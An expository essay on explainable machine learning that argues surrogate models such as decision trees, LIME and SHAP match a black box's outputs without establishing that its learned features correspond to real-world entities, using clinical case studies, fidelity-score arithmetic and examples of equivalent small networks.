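# Why surrogate models do not establish that a black-box model's learned features correspond to real-world entities

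## Black boxes, surrogates and the claim at issue

In explainable machine learning, a surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to the outputs of a complex model to explain it. The complex model is usually a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Surrogates tend to be short decision trees, lists of if-then rules or weighted sums of a few quantities. When a surrogate agrees closely with its black box and its rules make sense to an expert, readers often conclude that the black box has learned about the things those rules mention, such as a symptom, a disease or a cause. The agreement is not enough to support that conclusion. A case from intensive care shows why readers find the conclusion natural and what it leaves untested.

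### A decision tree for sepsis patients

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, trained a neural network on the hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The network used the 35 vital signs and laboratory results in each hourly record to predict five yes-or-no outcomes, including whether the patient died in hospital and whether staff applied mechanical ventilation. The researchers then grew small decision trees that reproduce most of the network's predictions. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether the respiration rate exceeds some threshold. Each result determines the next test, until the last one gives a prediction.

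The tree for ventilation branches on FiO2 (the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes in), respiration rate, CO2 and paO2 (a measure of oxygen in the blood). A clinical expert on sepsis called this choice sensible, because all four measure the quality of breathing. The tree's prediction matched the network's on about 90% of the test examples.

The expert concluded only that the trees helped him see what the models might be doing and decide whether to trust them. The experiment did not test the stronger claim that the network has learned what failing breathing is. The outcome in the data is the staff's decision to ventilate, and staff also adjust the oxygen supply of patients they are worried about. A network could therefore predict ventilation by responding to failing lungs, to what the staff had already begun to do, or to both, and the same four names could appear on the tree in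 any of these cases.

The researchers and their expert reacted differently to the tree for death in hospital, which assigns high mortality to some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality to other young patients who have it. They began to suspect that variables missing from the data had affected the training, rather than concluding that the network had discovered something about organ failure. That was probably the right reaction. The mortality tree's agreement with the network was somewhat lower, at 81%, but the bigger difference was that only the ventilation tree fitted what a doctor already believed. The doctor's knowledge made that tree medically plausible, and no one had checked it against the inside of the network.

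This is also a favourable case for surrogates, because Wu and colleagues pushed their network towards being tree-like by penalising it during training whenever describing its behaviour required a large tree. An ordinary network is not trained this way, and Wu and colleagues warn that simple explanations fitted to one afterwards tend to oversimplify its logic.

### Input variables and learned features

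A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe the standard arrangement, in which an input layer receives the data, hidden layers process it, and an output layer delivers the prediction. A unit in a hidden layer typically takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and sends the result onwards. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network's predictions on known cases move closer to the recorded answers. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a function from inputs to outputs.

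The sepsis network works through a patient's record hour by hour and carries forward a running summary of 100 numbers. Write $x_t$ for the 35 readings at hour $t$ and $z_t$ for the 100 numbers. For any one of the outcomes, the network then computes

$$z_t = F(x_t, z_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sigma(w \cdot z_t).$$

The first formula updates the summary using the new readings and the previous hour's summary. The second takes a weighted sum of the 100 numbers and maps it to a number between 0 and 1, so that the result $\hat{y}_t$ can serve as a probability. Training determines both the update rule $F$ and the weights $w$.

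The 35 entries of $x_t$ are input variables, which people chose, measured and named before training. A learned feature, by contrast, is a pattern that the network computes from its inputs and uses for its output. In this network, the learned features are in $z_t$. One of its 100 numbers, or some combination of them, might rise as a patient's breathing worsens, or it might follow a mixture of readings that has no medical name. Training shapes $z_t$ only through its effect on the predictions, and none of the 100 numbers comes with a label.

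The researchers fitted their trees in the usual way, to pairs of inputs and the network's predictions for them. *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension* notes that such a surrogate requires no information about the black box's internal workings. The branches of the ventilation tree therefore test entries of $x_t$, not $z_t$. "FiO2" is on the tree because it was a column heading in the dataset. A tree fitted to a badly trained network on the same data, or even to one with random weights, would use names from the same list.

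Philosophers who defend surrogates accept this point. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, argues that very simple surrogates can give lay users a real understanding of an opaque model, but only if the inputs already represent things those users recognise. On his account, the method requires meaningful names from the start, so we learn nothing about the network by finding them on the finished tree. This is easy to miss because machine-learning papers commonly use "feature" both for the input columns and for what a network computes from them, and a sentence like "the tree shows the features the model uses" can be read either way.

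### Epistemic opacity

The network can be called a black box even though the 100 numbers are stored in a computer's memory, because opacity depends on what a person knows about a process. Much of this discussion starts from a definition the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, which Boge quotes in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*: a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which the person could not know all of those elements, given the kind of being that person is.

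Opacity in this sense is relative to a person, and a model can be opaque even when nothing about it is hidden. The people who built the sepsis network can print out every weight. The network is still opaque to them because, as Beisbart and Räz say of deep networks in general, training and prediction involve more computational steps than a person can follow in a reasonable time. Having the weights also does not make it easy to match the activity of the units to features that people recognise in the data.

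The definition is vague about which elements are "epistemically relevant". Boge discusses Durán's proposal that they are the elements that help to justify the model's results. On this reading, long and varied testing might be enough, without anyone looking inside the model. Boge finds the reading too narrow and also includes whatever a person needs to understand the model. For someone asking whether the sepsis network has a feature for failing breathing, the relevant elements must include the learned features, and the surrogate is built without them.

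Engineers also use the word "surrogate" for a fast emulator that replaces a slow simulation, such as one of airflow. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that this is a different use, because the emulator is meant to save computing time and is often a black box itself.

### The inference in four steps

Let $f$ be the real-world relation, for instance between a patient's condition and outcome. Let $h$ be the black-box model that researchers train to predict it, and $g$ the surrogate that they fit to $h$. The reasoning from a good surrogate to real-world entities goes as follows.

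1. $g$ agrees with $h$.
2. So $g$ shows how $h$ works.
3. So the features that $h$ has learned are those named in $g$.
4. So those features correspond to real things.

In step 4, a learned feature "corresponds" to a real entity or property when it stands for that entity or property, and not merely for something that usually accompanies it. A feature can be useful for prediction without meeting this condition.

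Three links have to hold for the conclusion to follow. The link from surrogate to outputs is the agreement in step 1, which researchers report as a fidelity score. This agreement comes in degrees, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement measured on data from exact equality, $g(x) = h(x)$ for every input in the domain. Steps 2 and 3 depend on the link from outputs to internal features, which requires evidence that $h$ produces its outputs by way of the features that $g$ suggests. Step 4 depends on the link from internal features to the world, which requires a comparison with $f$, and $f$ played no part in fitting $g$. *Faithful to What?* (2025) gives a small example of how much comparisons with $h$ and $f$ can differ. Its linear surrogate closely matched a network trained on medical insurance costs but underperformed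 on the actual costs. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls a lack of evidence for this last link "link uncertainty".

Much of the argument's appeal comes from step 2, because "how $h$ works" has two meanings. It can mean which outputs go with which inputs, in which case step 2 does little more than restate step 1 and doesn't support step 3. It can also mean the procedure inside $h$ that produces the outputs. That meaning would support step 3, but step 2 would no longer follow from step 1. Páez explicitly places his surrogates under the first meaning, saying that they relate to their targets at the level of the function computed and contain no information about the algorithm that computes it. Beisbart and Räz likewise describe methods that explain a model after training as studying inputs and outputs without answering how the model works.

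Other writers are less careful. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, propose that a decision tree "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model" if it approximates the model well. A charitable reader can take this to mean that the tree and the black box compute roughly the same function, but the wording suggests more. *Beyond the Black Box*, a review of artificial intelligence in neurosurgery, tells clinicians that a tree or linear model fitted to a deep network's prediction for a specific case "provides a transparent rationale". This is the second meaning, because a rationale is a reason on which the prediction rests.

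Wanyonyi, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced machine learning and hybrid ensemble approaches for Coronary Heart Disease prediction*, go from step 1 to something like step 4 within a few sentences. Their black box combines several models trained on survey data from the United States. They fitted a tree to its predictions and describe the tree's fidelity as high. Because the first branch tests physical activity, they suggest that activity is "the most influential factor in stratifying cardiovascular risk". This is a claim about cardiovascular risk in people, but the evidence for it is the position of a self-reported survey answer on a tree fitted to a model's predictions. A separate analysis in the paper scores how much each input contributes to the predictions, and it ranks age first and physical activity second. Their reading of the tree is therefore doubtful even as an account of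 which inputs matter most to the model.

Surrogates may not be widely used in medicine. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a scoping review, found surrogate or simplification methods in only 5 of the 305 studies it covered. But the pattern of reasoning is common and natural enough to be worth examining.

### What the thesis is

Bastani and colleagues also describe a case in which someone did check a surrogate against the world. Their black box was a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees, and it classified patients as being at high or low risk of type II diabetes. In the tree they extracted from it, one group of branches applies to patients over 50 with high cholesterol and classifies those with any of several listed diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection, as low risk. The effect was present in both the forest and the data. A hasty reader might have concluded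 that one of these conditions protects against diabetes.

A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known relationship to diabetes risk, and suggested that patients who have them are more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year, who may have recommended steps to lower their risk. The researchers then found that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visit did have a higher risk of diabetes than those with one. The diagnosis was probably a proxy, something that accompanies the property of interest in the data and lets a model predict without responding to the property itself. The surrogate tree revealed this odd pattern when a ranking of the inputs by overall influence had not, but explaining it required a physician's knowledge and a new comparison in the patient records.

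However well the surrogate $g$ agrees with $h$, the agreement does not establish that the learned features of $h$ correspond to real-world entities. They may still do so. The sepsis network may well contain a feature that stands for failing breathing, but the ventilation tree is compatible both with a network that has such a feature and with one that doesn't.

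## How a surrogate is fitted and what its fidelity score measures

The ventilation tree matched the sepsis network on about 90% of the test examples. That figure is a fidelity score, and the conclusions it can support depend on how researchers obtain it. In *An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics*, Moreira, Sindhgatta and colleagues (2020) give a general algorithm for fitting a surrogate to any black box, which can be summarized in four steps.

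1. Choose a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, usually the training data of $h$.
2. Run $h$ on each input and record its output $h(x_i)$.
3. Choose a simple kind of model, such as a decision tree or a linear formula, and fit $g$ to the pairs $(x_i, h(x_i))$.
4. Run $g$ on the inputs as well, and score how closely $g(x_i)$ agrees with $h(x_i)$.

None of these steps uses the true outcomes. If the sepsis network wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the second step records a death, and a good surrogate copies the mistake. As Moreira and colleagues put it, the surrogate learns from the black box's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

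A global surrogate covers the whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate covers only inputs near a single case and explains the prediction for that case.

### Extracted trees

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, an early global method from the 1990s that grows a decision tree from a trained neural network. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of data as it works down the tree, because every test splits the examples into smaller groups. TREPAN generates new inputs and runs the network on them, so that it can consider at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test. It always extends the tree at the point where doing so could increase fidelity the most, based on how many inputs reach that point and how often the tree and the network disagree about them.

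Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 tests and tried the method on four tasks. On test examples, the trees agreed with their networks 94.1% of the time for heart disease, 95.9% for US Congress voting records, 92.4% for finding protein-coding regions in DNA and 85.7% for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The extracted trees also predicted the true classes better than trees grown directly from the data. The promoter tree agreed with the true classes slightly more often than with the network.

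Craven and Shavlik describe such a tree as approximating "the concept represented by a given network". They define this concept as the function that the network computes, so the phrase does not refer to an idea somewhere inside the network. TREPAN needs only the network's answers, so, as they point out, it could also extract a tree from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each new case with stored examples and has no hidden layers.

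### Agreement rate and R squared

When the outputs are classes, such as "ventilated" and "not ventilated", the usual fidelity score is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the two models give the same class:

$$A = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } g(x_i) = h(x_i)}{n}.$$

When the outputs are numbers, researchers mostly use R squared. Write $\bar{h}$ for the average of the recorded outputs of $h$. Then

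$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \bigl(g(x_i) - h(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(h(x_i) - \bar{h}\bigr)^2}.$$

This score is 1 if $g$ reproduces every output exactly, 0 if $g$ does no better than a constant guess of $\bar{h}$, and negative if $g$ does worse than that guess. One explanation toolkit uses these same two scores, as shown by code quoted in a GitHub discussion (2022). The first is named "accuracy" in the code, which is easy to misread because "accurate" here means that the surrogate matches the black box.

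Both formulas use only the outputs of $g$ and $h$. They don't include the true outcome, so a surrogate could score a perfect 1 for a network whose every prediction is wrong. They also don't include anything from inside $h$, such as the 100 numbers that the sepsis network carries from hour to hour, so replacing $h$ with a completely different model that gave the same outputs would not change the score.

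Even as a measure of agreement between outputs, a single score does not show where the surrogate and $h$ disagree. Suppose $h$ flags 5 patients in every 100 as likely to die. A surrogate that flags nobody agrees with $h$ about the other 95, so its agreement rate is 95%, although it has learned nothing about how $h$ distinguishes between patients. A second surrogate that flags the same 5 patients as $h$ and 5 others would also have an agreement rate of 95%.

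R squared shows how poor the first surrogate is. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the numerator is 5 and the denominator is 4.75, so R squared is about −0.05. But the second surrogate also makes five errors, so it gets the same score. To tell them apart, we have to score flagged and unflagged patients separately. The first surrogate matches $h$ on none of the 5 flagged patients and all of the other 95, while the second matches it on all 5 and on 90 of the 95. Similarly, the significance of the ventilation tree's 90% depends on how often the network predicts ventilation. If the network predicted it for only one record in ten, a tree that never predicted ventilation would also score 90%.

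### How the choice of inputs changes the surrogate

The first step of the procedure can determine what the surrogate appears to show. Suppose the black box is $h(x) = x^2$ and the surrogate is the least-squares line fitted to it.

If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best line is $g(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}$. Its slope is 0 because the fall of $h$ on the left cancels the rise on the right, so a reader of this surrogate would conclude that $x$ makes no difference to the output. For the same black box with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2, the best line is $g(x) = 2x - \tfrac{2}{3}$, and $x$ seems to matter a great deal.

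The first line's fidelity score, an R squared of 0, indicates a poor fit. The second line's R squared is about 0.94, which doesn't reveal that the line gives roughly −2.67 at $x = -1$, where $h$ gives 1, or that it gets the direction of the effect wrong for every negative input. The 0.94 is correct for the inputs used to compute it but doesn't carry over to others.

So a fidelity score such as "90%" is incomplete without a statement of the inputs it was measured on. *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a 2026 review of models that adapt to context, defines the design goal as balancing simplicity against fidelity on a stated "use set" of inputs. It also advises researchers to report what share of test cases have an acceptable local fit and to flag the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

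Methods that generate their own inputs can also produce unrealistic ones. TREPAN draws the value of each input variable at random from that variable's own distribution, subject to the tests further up the tree, so each value is realistic by itself but the combination may not be. On the sepsis data, a method like this could combine one patient's oxygen supply with another's blood oxygen and produce a patient who could hardly exist. The network had no such patients to learn from, so its answers about them are more or less accidental, but a surrogate is still credited for agreeing with them.

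### LIME

Local surrogates rely on the fact that a complicated function can look simple over a short stretch. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain how a model classified a particular text, LIME deletes random selections of its words, runs the model on each altered version and records the outputs. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words to those outputs, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. LIME presents the words with the largest coefficients as the explanation.

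In symbols, let $x$ be the case to explain, $u$ an altered version of it, and $u'$ a list of ones and zeros recording which words are still present in $u$. LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{u} \pi_x(u)\,\bigl(h(u) - g(u')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(u) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,u)^2}{s^2}\right).$$

The proximity weight $\pi_x(u)$ shrinks as the distance $D(x,u)$ grows, and the width $s$ sets how quickly. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short. For text, it is infinite for any formula with more than $K$ words, a limit the user chooses. In practice, the algorithm selects $K$ words first and then fits their coefficients.

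Ribeiro and colleagues say that the terms of a LIME explanation need not be the features that the model uses. An image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel, but LIME explains its predictions in terms of patches of similar pixels, because people can recognise patches. They also note that patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", since the tone belongs to the whole picture.

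A line fitted to $h(x) = x^2$ in a narrow neighbourhood has a slope of about 2 around $x = 1$ and about 0 around $x = 0$, and each line describes $h$ well nearby. A linear surrogate may fit a trained model less closely. In *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall (2018) simulated data in which four input variables determined the outcome and eight were pure noise, trained a black box on them, and fitted local linear surrogates at three cases. The surrogates had R squared values of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40. In the third case, a noise variable made the largest contribution to the explanation, and Hall could not tell from the explanation alone whether LIME or the black box was at fault.

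A global tree did better in the same simulation and prominently displayed the four variables that mattered. People who read such a tree assume that variables which appear high up and often are important to the black box. But Hall knew beforehand which variables mattered, and warns that there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate tree represents its black box.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input variables by a rule from game theory. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the case's variables one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. These changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all orders. The average change for variable $i$ is its Shapley value, $\phi_i$.

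This does not sound like fitting a surrogate, but Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression gives the same numbers. The surrogate is

$$g(u') = \phi_0 + \phi_1 u'_1 + \dots + \phi_M u'_M,$$

where $u'_i$ is 1 if variable $i$ has its actual value and 0 if it is absent. Their KernelSHAP method therefore works much like LIME with a different weighting. A combination with $k$ of the $M$ variables present has the weight

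$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

With four variables, a combination with one or three present has a weight of 0.25, and a combination with two present has a weight of 0.125. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as more variables are switched off. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the two weightings divide non-linear effects among the variables in significantly different ways.

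When all the variables are present or all are absent, the weight is infinite, which forces $g$ to match $h$ exactly. The contributions therefore always add up to the prediction for the case being explained. The match is guaranteed only at these two points, although it can look like perfect fidelity. For example, suppose one black box multiplies its two inputs and another averages them, where 0 stands for "absent". For the input (1, 1), both give 1, and SHAP credits each variable with ½ in both. For the input (1, 0), the SHAP surrogate gives ½ for both models, but the multiplying model gives 0 and the averaging model gives ½. The surrogate is therefore exact for the averaging model but wrong about the multiplying model as soon as one variable changes.

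### Rudin's argument about imperfect surrogates

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks imperfect fidelity is a reason to avoid surrogate explanations altogether in high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations "must be wrong" because a surrogate completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box, and nobody would then need the black box. So a surrogate worth having alongside the black box must differ from it somewhere.

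Part of this is true by definition. If $g$ and $h$ are different functions, they give different outputs for at least one input. But a simpler formula need not be a different function. Imagine a tiny network with two hidden units, one computing $\max(0, x)$ and the other $\max(0, -x)$, and an output layer that subtracts the second from the first. Then

$$h(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x$$

for every $x$, and the surrogate $g(x) = x$ is simpler than the network and never wrong about its output. (It also contains no trace of the two hidden units.)

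Rudin allows for such cases in a parenthesis, saying that the original model would then be interpretable. That is true for two hidden units, where anyone can check the algebra. But a large network might have an equivalent short formula that nobody knows, and the network would remain opaque to its users until someone found the formula and proved it equivalent. So "must be wrong" is too strong. Ribeiro and colleagues claim more carefully that complete faithfulness is "often impossible" without a complete description of the model. Exact short equivalents are probably rare for networks trained on real data, and even 100% agreement on a test set would not prove that someone had found one. Rudin's practical advice still holds, because anyone with an exact and readable surrogate could use it in place of the black box.

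Rudin also argues that an explanation with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the time, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. I think this conclusion is too strong, at least for outputs, because anyone who has both models can run them on the case in question and see whether they agree. How much the 10% matters also depends on which cases are in it. However, running both models doesn't show whether they agree for the same reasons. Rudin raises this as a separate objection, which would hold even if agreement were perfect, and her example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the US justice system.

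She proposes calling these models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That seems to me an accurate description of what the four steps produce.

### Repeated runs and rival methods

LIME and KernelSHAP sample their altered inputs at random, so a second run on the same model and case can give a different explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) finds substantial disagreement between reruns across several datasets and models, even for high-confidence predictions, and sometimes the top-ranked variable changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports much less disagreement. In that study, KernelSHAP's variance was 0.007 between reruns, compared with 0.145 between different models, and TreeSHAP, a version for tree-based models that needs no random sampling, gave identical results every time.

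The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. The first study used computing budgets like those of deployed systems and found that measures based on the size of the contributions can understate changes in their order. The variance can therefore be small even when the variable at the top of the list changes.

LIME has a worse reputation for instability, though its stability also depends on the setting. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) explained each of 100 images ten times with LIME and compared the rankings of the ten most important patches. The agreement was 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, but all ten runs divided the image into the same patches, so only the random sampling could vary. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each patient as a precaution. Repetition averages out the sampling noise, but it does not remove the effects of the user's other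 choices. According to *Regional Explanations* (2026), these include the sampling distribution and the width of the neighbourhood, and the usual sampling ignores dependencies between variables.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compared LIME and KernelSHAP on the same 120 cases. The black box was a random forest that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. At the settings used, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP. Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the unchanged forest. With three bands, this changed ages by 6.4 years on average.

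The forest's yes-or-no prediction changed for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the banding, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same prediction while SHAP's contribution for age changed by more than reruns would normally explain. LIME's local R squared stayed almost constant even where its coefficients changed, so the fidelity score did not reflect the change. However, the ranking of the variables hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. The forest was also receiving different ages, so some of the change in the explanations may correctly reflect its response, as Patel acknowledges.

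Different methods also disagree about the same model. On a credit-risk task, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important variables but ranked them quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43 among those eight. That correlation is too uncertain to rely on because it is based on only eight variables. But LIME's top variable, whether the borrower owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *PLEX* (2025) compared LIME with a new method for explaining how language models classify the emotion in a sentence. The two methods gave the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50%.

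The two methods in each pair can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier example of $h(x) = x^2$, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, a local line at $x = 0$ has a slope of 0, which suggests that $x$ has no influence. SHAP compares the output at $x = 0$, which is 0, with the average output, ⅓, and assigns $x$ a value of −⅓. Both results are correct, because the slope describes how the output changes near 0 and the Shapley value describes how the output at 0 differs from the average. But a reader who wants to know whether the model "uses" $x$ will get a different impression from each.

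Global surrogates such as decision trees can also be unstable. Páez, who prefers global surrogates to local methods, concedes that decision trees are very sensitive to small changes in the data, because a different test near the top alters everything below it. Patel mentions a further weakness of local methods, drawn from earlier work. Someone can deliberately build a model for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

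The form of the surrogate can also make explanations of different models agree. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) explained sets of different models trained for the same task. LIME tended to rank the same variable first for every model in a set, whereas SHAP preserved more of the variation between models. On wine-quality data, all 27 models had the same top variable for practically every test case, and the paper concludes that the models mirror the variable's true importance. That may be right, since the dataset is simple. But a linear surrogate removes some of the differences between models by construction, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* points out about LIME, so the 27 models could differ more than their explanations suggest.

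## Why a surrogate does not show which features the black box has learned

Better methods might make surrogates more stable and raise their fidelity. But even a surrogate that agreed with its black box on every possible input and came out the same on every run would not show which features the black box has learned. Different internal workings can produce exactly the same outputs, and the terms in a surrogate come from the person who fits it.

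### Two networks for one function

The absolute value of a number, $|x|$, is its size without its sign, so 3 and −3 both have an absolute value of 3. Engineers build many networks from a unit called a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. In symbols, $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Here are two small networks that use it:

$$h_1(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad h_2(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x.$$

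The second network gives $2x - x = x$ for positive $x$ and $0 - x = -x$ for negative $x$, so both networks compute $|x|$ for every $x$. The first has one hidden unit for how far $x$ is above zero and another for how far it is below. The second has only the unit for positive values, plus a skip connection that carries $x$ straight to the output.

| Network | Hidden quantities at $x = 3$ | Hidden quantities at $x = -3$ | Output in both cases | Output at $x = 3$ with the ReLU($x$) unit switched off |
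|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 3 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 3 and 3 | 0 and −3 | 3 | −3 |

The last column shows that damaging the same unit affects the two networks differently, so the difference between them is more than notation.

A surrogate cannot reflect this difference, because it is fitted to outputs that are identical for both networks. Given the same random draws, LIME, SHAP or TREPAN will return the same surrogate for each network, however many extra inputs they use. The rule "if $x$ is negative, change its sign; otherwise leave it unchanged" is an exact and readable surrogate for both, but neither network contains a test for whether $x$ is negative.

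Someone who already knows a lot about a network can learn more about its mechanism from its outputs. If a network has just two ReLU units, no added constants and no skip connection, it can compute $|x|$ only as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, apart from changes of scale. But this conclusion relies on the network's architecture, which is not part of the surrogate, and it can fail if constants are allowed. For example, $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x+5) + 5$ also needs only two hidden units, and it equals $|x|$ for every $x \geq -5$. Networks trained on real data usually have far more units, and so have many more ways to produce the same outputs.

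A short surrogate rule is only weak evidence that the network learned a simple mechanism, because what counts as simple depends on the building blocks. If a tree with a few branches reproduces everything the network does, the network may sometimes have learned those branches too, but a function that is simple for a tree may not be simple for a network. An ordinary regression tree predicts a constant at the end of each branch, so it needs a great many branches to approximate $|x|$ closely over a wide range, while a network needs two ReLU units. A tree can represent a sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a single branch, but a network of ReLU units can only approximate it with a steep slope.

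Some alternative mechanisms differ only trivially. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez cites a standard deep learning textbook, which notes that swapping a model's hidden variables with each other gives an equivalent model. Such a swap moves the features without changing them. The two absolute-value networks differ more seriously, since no reordering turns one set of hidden quantities into the other. Páez also concludes that, because equivalent models exist, no one can verify which of them generated a given output. That is true of someone who sees only the outputs, but it seems wrong about developers, who can look up the weights of the model they are running even if they cannot interpret them.

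### Factorials and Marr's levels

The same thing happens in ordinary software. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* gives the example of computing factorials. To find the factorial of 7 (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040), a recursive program puts off multiplying by 7 until it has the factorial of 6, puts off multiplying by 6 until it has the factorial of 5, and so on down to 1, then works back through the multiplications. An iterative program keeps a running product and multiplies it by a counter that climbs to 7. Partway through, the recursive program holds a stack of unfinished multiplications, while the iterative one holds a few numbers. Both produce the same table of factorials, so a surrogate fitted to that table would be the same for both.

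Sullivan uses this example to argue that scientists don't always need to know how a model is implemented. If a climate model computes factorials somewhere, scientists can understand the climate just as well without knowing which program computes them. Many users of black boxes don't need such details either. A doctor who only wants to know when a sepsis model tends to raise an alarm can ignore its hidden quantities. But Sullivan adds that people do need the details when their question is about the implementation itself, and the question of which features $h$ has learned is about its implementation.

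The vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, from 1982, make this distinction more precise. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, such as the factorial of a given number. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, such as a running product and a counter. The implementation level concerns the physical machinery, which could be a chip or a person with a pencil. (Sullivan uses "implementation" more broadly, to include much of what Marr would call algorithmic.)

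Learned features belong to Marr's algorithmic level, because a network computes them on the way to its output. Using the same levels, Páez writes that surrogates relate to their targets "entirely at the computational level", and he calls them inadequate for developers who want to intervene in a model at the other two levels.

### Inputs that move together

Even a surrogate that agrees perfectly with the black box $h$ on real data may not show which input variables $h$ uses. Suppose a hospital takes each patient's temperature with two devices that always agree, and records both readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the black box uses only the first reading, $h = x_1$, it agrees on every record with the surrogate $g = x_2$, which uses only the second. The surrogate would also agree on every record if $h$ averaged the two readings or computed $3x_1 - 2x_2$.

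This can happen even when the variables do not match exactly. If two variables have a correlation of $r$, the best straight-line fit of one to the other has an R squared of $r^2$. With a correlation of 0.95, a surrogate can therefore score about 0.90 using only a variable that $h$ ignores.

Unlike the absolute-value problem, this one has a remedy if researchers can run $h$ on new inputs. They can set $x_1$ to 39 degrees and $x_2$ to 37. A model that uses only the first device then gives 39, a model that uses only the second gives 37, the average gives 38 and the last formula gives 43. LIME and KernelSHAP often separate linked variables in this way. However, the training data contained no such patient, and the model's output for one may have little bearing on the patients it will be used for. People outside a company also often lack the access needed to run the model.

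Models that perform equally well can also have different inputs. Páez describes a study of 165,000 cases in which judges decided whether to release or detain defendants before trial. A simple rule that used only age and previous failures to appear in court did about as well as random forests trained on 64 variables. Their similar performance does not show that the forests ignored the other 62 variables.

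### The analyst's vocabulary

In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) distinguish two tasks in explaining a model, approximation and translation. Approximation replaces a complex model with a simpler function, and fitting a surrogate is one way to do this. Translation redescribes the model's quantities in terms that people understand.

Renftle and colleagues call a quantity an interpreted attribute if people can understand it and talk about it, such as a word in an email. A technical attribute exists only for the machine's use. A model's inputs and intermediate results can both be technical attributes. The classification depends on the audience, since an email server's administrator may understand a sender's IP address while an ordinary user does not.

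Their main example, a spam filter, shows how much the difficulty of translation varies. If the filter receives a single bit that is 1 whenever an email contains the word "money", the translation is trivial. The filter might instead use a number calculated from a long numerical encoding of the email. That number might correlate with the presence of "money", but nobody would know without investigating. It might also match no term people use to describe emails, in which case there is nothing to translate it into.

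Renftle and colleagues argue that a surrogate describing an image classifier in terms of individual pixels will either have low fidelity or be almost as complex as the classifier. People describe pictures in terms of shapes and objects, so a readable surrogate needs such terms, and the analyst has to supply them. If the classifier has learned a pattern for which the analyst has no word, the fitting procedure can only combine the supplied terms to approximate the classifier's outputs.

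Giving a surrogate better input features can make it match the model more closely without revealing anything about the inside of the model. Suppose a health model receives people's weight and height, and flags everyone whose body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is above 30. A surrogate decision tree fitted to weight and height needs many branches to approximate this rule. If the analyst adds a column for body mass index, a single branch reproduces every flag. This match does not show that the model has learned the concept of body mass index, because the analyst supplied that concept to the tree.

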